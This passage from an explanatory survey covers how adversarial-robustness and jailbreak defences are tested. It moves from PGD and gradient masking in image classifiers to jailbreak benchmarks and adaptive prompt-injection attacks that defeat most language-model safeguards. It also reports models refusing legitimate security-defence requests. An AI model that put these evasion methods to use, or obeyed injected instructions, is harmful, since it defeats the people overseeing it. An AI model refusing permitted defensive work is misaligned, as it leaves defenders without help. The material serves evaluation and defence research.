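Here x(t) is the image after t steps and y is its correct label. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value that is more than ε from its original value to that limit, so the image stays inside the norm ball.

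A toy classifier labels images with only two pixels, a and b. It computes the score s = 2a − 3b + 0.4 and answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The original image is a cat with a = 0.60 and b = 0.40. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.10 in total and uses a step size of α = 0.06. The loss is ln(1 + e^−s), which rises as s falls, so every step lowers a and raises b.

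| Stage | a | b | Score | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.513 | Cat |
| After step 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.644 | Cat |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.798 | Dog |
| Step 2, after projection | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.744 | Dog |

The attack succeeds because the projected image is within the limit and the classifier's answer is wrong. In a linear model like this one, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so PGD finds the image with the highest loss within the limit. Changing both pixels by ε lowers the score by at most 5ε, so the answer stays correct for any limit below 0.08, and the attack succeeds for any limit above it. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the image, and the attack can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though another image within the limit has a higher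 loss. Testers therefore repeat the attack from several random starting points.

Developers measure robust accuracy by running the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on every test image. They can also use PGD for adversarial training, in which they attack each training image and teach the model the right label for the result.

### How a model can hide its gradients

Suppose someone multiplies the toy classifier's score by 1,000. Every image gets the same answer as before, so the classifier is just as easy to fool. But the score of the original image is now 400, and the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by about e^−400. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds both that difference and the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so it stays at the original image, and the tester wrongly concludes that the classifier is robust.

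In gradient masking, a model has no gradients that an attacker can use, but inputs that fool it still exist. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrate the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, the same attack worked much better.

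An attacker can get past a defence that only masks gradients by rescaling the scores, replacing the component that obscures the gradient with a smoother one, or trying many inputs and watching the output. Such a defence protects only against attacks that use the model's original gradient unchanged.

### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested the nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof among those accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the threat model set by each defence's own paper.

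Some of the seven defenses used a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit. Its inventors built a special attack for such inputs, also used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and his colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone did better, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

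Other defences made random changes to each image. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and its inventors' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They had ruled out an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. In the retest, the attack averaged the gradient over a sample of the random choices at each step, and accuracy fell to zero.

Long chains of calculation can also ruin a gradient, because multiplying many small or large numbers together makes it vanish or explode. PixelDefend used such a chain to clean up each image before classification. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and described an attack on the whole system as impractical. The retest computed the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged, and this attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

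The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and the retest could not refute either claim. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of about 8/255. The other seven defences failed, which is a high proportion for papers that had passed expert review. The nine included nearly all of the conference's white-box defences.

### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

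By 2020 nearly all inventors of defences tested them with adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and showed that all thirteen were substantially less robust than claimed, though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Researchers later found the same problem with defences for language models.

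One of the thirteen, Ensemble Diversity, combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels, in the hope that an image that fooled one network would not fool the rest. The original paper reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Nothing in the design seemed likely to hide gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues noticed oddities in the published results. One was that at a limit of 0.02 the defence scored higher than a leading model with adversarial training, by 30.4% to 27.8%, and the paper did not comment on this. Another was that an attack worked better when it started from the original image than from a random point.

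The inventors ran their attacks for ten steps, each a tenth of the limit ε. The steps added up to exactly ε, so an attack starting from the original image could reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step went in the same direction. From a random starting point, the edge could be up to twice as far away. The tests included several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD and could be expected to fail in the same cases.

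Tramèr and colleagues took the inventors' own code and trained model and changed only the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| The different attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggested that it had reached its limit. The other attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. The model was the same from the first row to the last, so the 48% reflected the weakness of the first attack.

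Other retests found other mistakes. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | Retested | Weakness of the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients valid only over tiny distances, and on attacks built against other models |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | A numerically unstable calculation spoiled the gradient |
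| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks instead of averaging gradients at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Did not average over the defence's random choices |

Some of the thirteen defences kept some accuracy in the retest. The model underneath Mixup Inference already had an accuracy of 42.5%, so the retest removed nearly all of the claimed improvement but not the benefit of the model's training. ME-Net's underlying network had some robustness even without adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues say that the ideas behind the defences may have merit. But ME-Net combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same kind of network over 40% accuracy. Hidden gradients had probably weakened the attacks used in training as well as those used in testing, so the model wasn't trained on the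 images it most needed to learn from.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the results do not give a failure rate for defences in general. They did publish results for every defence they had selected at the start. They also shared the attacks with the defences' inventors, and all but one replied and agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the tools for a proper test already existed and that the problem was how people used them.

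### Checks that expose a weak attack

When an attack fails, a tester cannot tell directly whether the model is robust or the attack is poor. But some results are impossible or very unlikely if the attack is working, and Carlini and colleagues collected these in a checklist.

An attack with no limit on size should always succeed, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The error-correcting-codes defence reported nearly 40% at that limit. Its inventors had cited the fall in accuracy at larger limits as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy above 10% at a limit of 0.5 showed that their attack was broken.

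Adding steps should not make an attack weaker, and a many-step attack should beat a single-step one. If doubling the number of steps still lowers the model's accuracy, the attack had not finished and the accuracy measured with fewer steps was too high. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Enlarging the norm ball should not make the model look more robust, since the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one.

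Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because an attacker with the model's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper, where images made to fool a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Random guessing provides a similar test. If the model misclassifies any of a hundred thousand random images within the allowed distance of the original, and projected gradient descent (PGD) found no error there, the gradients are misleading.

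Testers also need to combine the results of their attacks image by image, counting an image as fooled if any attack fools it. If one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 70, each alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, and a paper that reports only its best attack will report 60%. An attacker can try both on every image, so the robust accuracy is 30%.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, so an ineffective defence could satisfy all of it. One of the thirteen defences is nearly an example. It used a separate detector for each category to reject altered images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive because its inventors seemed to have done everything right. But the inventors' own adaptive attack raised the scores of all the wrong detectors together, although an attacker needs to fool only one. A version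 that targeted each wrong category in turn reduced accuracy from 55% to 37% for one form of the defence and from 30% to 11% for the other, with 5% of harmless images wrongly rejected. No general check would have revealed the mistake, because finding it required comparing the attack's formula with the attacker's goal.

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that researchers published ten papers proposing defences for every paper that retested existing ones. For the nine conference defences, rebuilding the systems took five times as long as testing them, because the inventors of only four had released complete code. All thirteen teams in the 2020 study released their code or supplied it on request.

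### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To address careless testing, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning, so the defense's inventor does not choose the settings. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and, when progress stalls, halve the step size and return to the best image found so far. One of these two uses a ratio of differences between the model's scores as its loss. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick with the toy classifier would not work. The third attack uses gradients in another way. The fourth sends up to 5,000 queries per image and is a black-box attack, so it can expose some kinds of gradient masking.

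The choice of loss and step size considerably affects the accuracy an attack leaves. Across 43 defended models, the most reliable ordinary form of PGD with the usual loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%, while the new step rule and new loss together left 48.53%. Croce and Hein then ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than originally published for all but two models, and a version that needed slightly more computation did so for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

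*RobustBench* (2020) turned the battery of attacks into a public ranking, in which every model faces the same images, norm ball and attacks. The inventor of a defence can no longer rise in the ranking by running an attack for ten steps instead of 250, and readers can compare two defences without reconstructing both sets of experiments. The standard also makes departures from it easy to interpret. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and omitted one of the four attacks, and reports that these changes make its accuracies about 0.5% higher than those in the ranking.

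Tramèr and colleagues, however, conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's results, because a fixed battery catches common mistakes such as a bad step size or badly scaled scores but cannot find a flaw specific to a new detector. Croce and Hein themselves offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Inventors may also adapt their defences to a battery they know in advance, much as a model can learn to resist only the attack used in its training. RobustBench therefore accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists the best known accuracy for each defence alongside the AutoAttack result, so the figure can be corrected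 when someone finds a stronger attack.

### The best CIFAR-10 result and its cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 98 models from the RobustBench ranking, published between 2018 and 2024, on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. A large network, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, had the highest robust accuracy, at 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* puts a different model of the same architecture first, so the order at the top depends on the version of the ranking.

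On 10,000 unaltered test images, the leading robust model makes 640 mistakes (93.6% accuracy), compared with 50 for the best ordinary classifier (99.50%). Under attack, the robust model makes 2,472 mistakes, while an ordinary classifier gets practically every image wrong.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different architectures. Over all 98 models, Bunzel finds an average loss of 12.01 percentage points against the best ordinary classifier, and 7.59 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The second figure is closer to the loss caused by the training itself. It is approximate because, for more than half of the 184 models he matched across all the rankings, Bunzel had no figure for the exact architecture and used a related one.

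Adversarial training has improved on the 47% of 2018, and unlike most rival defenses it has withstood repeated attempts to break it. But the leading model still gets about a quarter of the test images wrong under changes that people hardly notice, on a task with only ten categories. The 98 models average 53.44% robust accuracy, compared with 32.12% for models tested on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and 46.69% for models tested on ImageNet photographs, even though the limit there is only 4/255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the protection from adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another.

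The 75.28% is only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy for those 10,000 images and that norm ball. The four attacks may have missed changes within 8/255 that would make the model mislabel some of the 7,528 images it labelled correctly throughout. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large.

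## Tests with fixed sets of attacks on language models

Researchers have also built standard sets of attacks for language models. A typical benchmark has a list of harmful requests, a stored set of transformations that turn each request into a jailbreak, and a grader that classifies the model's answers as harmful or harmless. Testers use these classifications to compute an attack success rate. They choose the attacks before they examine the control and use the same ones on every model, as in RobustBench.

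A test with a fixed set of prompts is weaker than AutoAttack, which searches for images that fool the particular model being tested, because the prompts don't adapt to the model. It is also harder to score, because somebody has to read and judge each answer.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published its first complete jailbreak test in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who sends a single prompt through the public interface and reads the answer. This attacker cannot see the model's weights or the developer's standing instructions, and cannot follow up after a refusal.

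The team started with about 12,000 prompts from a public safety test and ran them on twelve models. They kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, then ranked these by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 clear, easily transformed prompts from the top 75 in each of eleven hazard categories, for a total of 264. Most models could therefore recognise the prompts as harmful, so the test could show whether an attack made them answer unsafely.

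MLCommons took twelve known attack techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It tried different settings of each technique on three models, using a separate set of prompts, and kept the settings that succeeded most often. It later dropped one attack from the results because the grader could not handle it. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers cannot train their models to resist those particular prompts.

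Maple and colleagues then gave each request to eight open-weight models, three small and five large, in plain form and in transformed versions. They call the difference in the share of safe answers between plain and transformed requests the resilience gap. Across all models and attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The average gap for the three small models was about 21 points.

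| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain request | Unsafe answers, under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers most on the requests that the models refused most reliably in plain form. A low rate of unsafe answers to plain requests is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. The rates for plain requests also come from small samples. Each hazard has 192 plain answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

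Neither overall percentage estimates how often these models help with harmful requests in general, because the team selected the requests based on how earlier models had responded to them. The 18.65% is also an average over attacks, and an attacker has no reason to pick one at random. The two most effective categories of attack had success rates of 35.7% and 32.8%, while four others had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The drop in the gap from 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark to 7.57 is not evidence of progress, because the models, requests, attacks and grader had all changed.

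Three of the large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused it, failed to understand the transformed request, or answered in a form the grader could not read. Maple and colleagues say their results do not distinguish between these explanations. A model that resists an attack only because it cannot understand the request may lose that protection when it becomes more capable.

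A single success rate also hides other differences. Two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and so need different repairs. Xu and colleagues' Security Cube framework has seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for automated judges. They apply it to 13 attacks, five defences and four judges, and report that the additional measures often contradict conclusions drawn from the success rate alone. They also find that many attacks reuse a few fixed patterns, so a set of a thousand prompts may contain far fewer distinct tests.

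Xu and colleagues' success rates are not comparable with those of MLCommons, because the attackers differ. Xu and colleagues let an attacker revise a prompt after seeing the model's reply and, in some tests, use the model's weights. They exclude attackers who can write the opening of the model's answer. Some interfaces let users do this, and a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it as one form of access.

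### What a known attack can prove

A single successful attack proves that the control fails, at least against anyone with the same access. Withstanding a fixed set of known attacks does not prove that the control is robust, because the developer may have blocked those specific prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 common jailbreak prompts to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, tested a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official programming interface.

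| What the attacker could write | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| The user's message and the standing instructions | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Both of these and the opening of the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates were between 98% and 100% in every domain. The attack that needed only the user's message had already been posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model unchanged. Struppek and colleagues describe the attacks as within reach of low-skill attackers because none required expertise in machine learning. No novices took part, so this is a judgement by specialists about the method, but copying a public prompt takes little skill.

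This is the same model that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack in the MLCommons benchmark. Both results can be correct, because the two tests used different hosts, hazards, attacks and graders. MLCommons measured an average over eleven attacks, while FAR.AI looked for attacks that worked. The FAR.AI result refutes a claim that the model withstands hostile inputs, even if its average is favourable in other tests, because a single public prompt defeated its refusals nearly every time.

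Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, relied on this asymmetry when they audited six defences that screen or alter a model's input. They chose attacks that nobody had tuned to the defences. The assumed attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and sends prompts that are already public. They reasoned that if a defence fails against off-the-shelf attacks, nobody needs a stronger attack to refute it. If the defences had passed, the audit would not have shown how well they withstand attackers who know about them, who usually do much better.

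The audit used 100 single-message jailbreaks and six open-weight models. Without any defence, four models refused all 100, while 24 succeeded against Phi-4 and 56 against Granite 4.1, for an average success rate of 13.33%. With the five defences that apply to single messages, the averages ranged from 10.66% to 16.00%. With erase-and-check, described earlier, the average was 13.16% however much text it deleted. This is consistent with the method's proof, which does not cover reworded requests.

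Pratap and colleagues also claim that defences can make a model less safe, but their other results give reason to doubt this. In their largest example, Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. However, Phi-4's reported rate fell from 24% to 11% with a filter designed to catch statistically unusual text, even though the filter flagged nothing in 3,000 records and so cannot have changed any answers. If the rate can move 13 points with a filter that did nothing, a 14-point rise is weak evidence of harm from SmoothLLM. The finding that the defences gave no consistent protection is much better supported.

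### Zero successes in 300 trials

Suppose a tester sends 300 attack prompts to the chat assistant, and none gets a harmful answer past the output classifier. If each prompt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p = 1%. A control with a failure rate above 1% would therefore let at least one attack through in more than 95% of such tests, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

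For n trials without a success, the limit is

> p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n unless n is small. Pratap and colleagues use a more cautious, two-sided version of this bound for a related purpose. It replaces 0.05 with 0.025, and for 300 trials it gives a limit of 1.2%.

The trials have to be independent, and benchmark prompts often are not. If the 300 prompts consist of ten requests in 30 versions each, and all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the limit is 26%. MLCommons has a milder form of this problem because it reuses the same 24 requests in each category for every attack.

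The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If a thousand prompts in a pool of a million work, a tester who draws 300 at random has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. The tester would then report a success rate below 1%, which is correct for random draws, since the true rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who finds one working prompt can use it every time, and their success rate may be close to 100%.

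In the audit of input defences, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single-message attacks, which puts the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 3%. When Pratap and colleagues spread the harmful goal over four messages, the attacks succeeded in 75.7% of conversations, even though another model was monitoring the conversation for harmful intent. These four-message attacks succeeded at least 5% of the time against each of the four models that had refused every single-message attack. The 3% limit was valid for single messages from that collection, but it doesn't cover an attacker who sends other inputs.

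Other tests confirm that single-message results poorly predict results in longer conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with single-message and multi-message attacks and found that the two produced different rankings. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% when the attacker could continue the conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest for conversations, at about 8%.

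The result can also change when somebody combines the same techniques more skilfully. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of 500 (46%) assembled with expert guidance.

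None of the 1,500 attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the other two models that held out. The 1,000 random attacks alone imply that at most 0.3% of such random combinations would work. FAR.AI does not treat this as proof of security. It calls the standard it published with the results a floor, meaning that a model should withstand documented techniques before anyone takes stronger claims about it seriously.

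### Forecasting rare failures

Even when nobody is searching for weaknesses, a failure rate below 1% may be far too high. If a million messages a day resemble those in the test, a limit of 1% allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To show by the same method that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from smaller tests. Because a model's answers vary, a query that has so far drawn only safe answers may still have a small chance of drawing a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Two queries that both got safe answers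 may have chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and counting failures would not reveal the difference.

The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually dangerous query. Jones and colleagues found that this rise is regular enough to extrapolate. Suppose, with simplified numbers, that the most dangerous query among 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the most dangerous among 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the most dangerous among 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the trend continues, the most dangerous query among ten million will have a probability of one in ten. Their method fits a curve to the highest probabilities in the sample and doesn't assume a tenfold rise each time.

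They report that such forecasts predicted the emergence of several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. This improves on counting failures, because a developer can also learn from queries that have not yet produced a failure. But the forecasts assume that the larger set of queries comes from the same source as the sample. An attacker who writes a new kind of prompt adds queries from a different source, and the developer cannot tell from the sample how dangerous the worst of those will be.

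### How graders get it wrong

Every attack success rate depends on the grader. A grader overcounts successes if it treats every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, since the model may have rambled or given useless advice. It undercounts if it misses harmful instructions that follow an apology or cannot read an encoded answer. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of the attacks they used. One reason they give is that some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request.

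The MLCommons grader is a group of language models that scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In nine of the eleven categories, a score of 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that endorses an attack would therefore be graded unsafe even if it contained no usable instructions. That is a reasonable standard for a general safety test, but a company that wants to know whether its classifier withholds usable help with a chemical weapon needs the score for practical help on its own.

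Maple and colleagues checked the grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 859 answers. The grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to increase false alarms. The human labels are also uncertain. One person labelled 819 of the answers. Nine people labelled the other 40, with an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two scales.

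These error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. If u is the true share of unsafe answers, then

> flagged share = u × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − u) × false-alarm rate

With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the grader would flag at least 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 18.65% under attack, so the answers used to check the grader were probably harder to judge than the typical benchmark answer. If the miss rate of 16.4% holds and there were no false alarms, the true rate of unsafe answers under attack would be 22.3%. If every flag were a false alarm, it would be zero. The published error rates are not enough to determine where the true rate falls in that range.

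This problem affects the resilience gap less, because errors that the grader makes equally often on plain and attacked answers largely cancel out when the two are compared. Maple and colleagues argue that their grader is stable enough to rank systems, but they accept that its errors may vary between attacks and systems, and they say that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge. A grader that wrongly flagged 11% of the plain answers and 18% of the attacked ones would by itself produce nearly the whole gap of 7.57 points. Testers therefore need to publish separate error rates for plain and attacked answers, measured on answers from the benchmark.

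### Refusals of harmless requests

Maple and colleagues point out that a model may resist attacks by rejecting anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Their benchmark cannot measure this because it contains only harmful requests, so they advise reading its scores alongside measures of the model's capabilities.

Other benchmarks test for over-refusal directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* has 450 prompts, which pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. Scale Labs' *Fortress* has more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts on topics such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a harmless prompt. It publishes a risk score and an over-refusal score for every model, so readers can see whether a model that refuses harmful requests also refuses harmless ones.

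Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the two kinds of error in one number. The company, which compares AI models, launched its Safety Index in December 2026 with five component tests, one of which it built to check whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

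Models with different faults can get the same average score. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of a weighted average and answering harmless ones counts for one third. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 80, and so does one that refuses 75% and answers 90%. The company with the chat assistant would want the two percentages reported separately, since they bear on different limits in its claim.

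Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' interfaces and runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety classifiers. A determined user would face the same conditions, but a closed model's score may include the protection of its filters, while an open model's score reflects only its training. A business that runs an open model behind its own filter would have to test that combination itself.

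Harmless test prompts may also understate how often refusals get in the way of real work. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 interactions from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the model refused 12.2% of them outright. It refused 43.8% of requests for help securing systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. It was 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the students explained that they were defending the system. A benchmark that counts every refusal as a success would reward the model for refusing such requests.

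## Tests with attacks adapted to the control

A fixed attack set shows how well a control withstands attacks designed for other systems. In an adaptive test, the tester first studies the control, decides which of its designers' assumptions is most likely to be false, and builds an attack to exploit that weakness. If the attack fails, the tester uses the result to revise it and tries again.

The chat assistant's output classifier was trained on examples to recognize forbidden help. An adaptive tester would look for answers that a chemist could use but that the classifier scores as harmless, and would learn from every block notice. A list of public jailbreaks hardly tests the classifier, because people wrote them mostly to overcome a model's refusals.

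An attack algorithm that revises its attempts does not make a test adaptive unless someone has tailored it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues object that researchers often take a general-purpose algorithm from earlier work and run it unchanged, on a small computing budget. They consider tests of language-model defences worse in this respect than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier.

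### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, retested twelve defences of four kinds. Three add protective text to the model's input (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO). Three train the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Four use a separate detector to screen the model's input or output (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor). The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

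They used four kinds of attacker, choosing for each defence the ones they thought most likely to beat it. The first follows gradients, which requires white-box access, and they used it only on RPO. The second is a language model that proposes attacks, receives the defended system's response and a score, and is trained further to favour attacks that score well. They also gave this attacker the methods section of the paper that introduced each defence. The third is a search program that uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario, and the fourth is human attackers.

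Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace developed by researchers at ETH Zurich. An agent carries out a task for a user, such as summarising a calendar entry, and reads data in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which an attack worked, and the fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. All rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is a separate model.

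| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. For the two prompting defences, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with the fixed attack and more than 95% with the search. However, the 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced even the fixed attack's success.

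The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios when the model had no defence. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

The defences outside AgentDojo did no better. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They beat StruQ in every case tried. The original papers for most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

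An attacker that learns from a score may find ways to raise it that show nothing about the defence's robustness. The trained attacker used against StruQ did this, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the reported attacks by hand. Grading errors are more dangerous here than in a fixed test, because training the attacker to raise its score can lead it to exploit them.

### What the designers assumed about attackers

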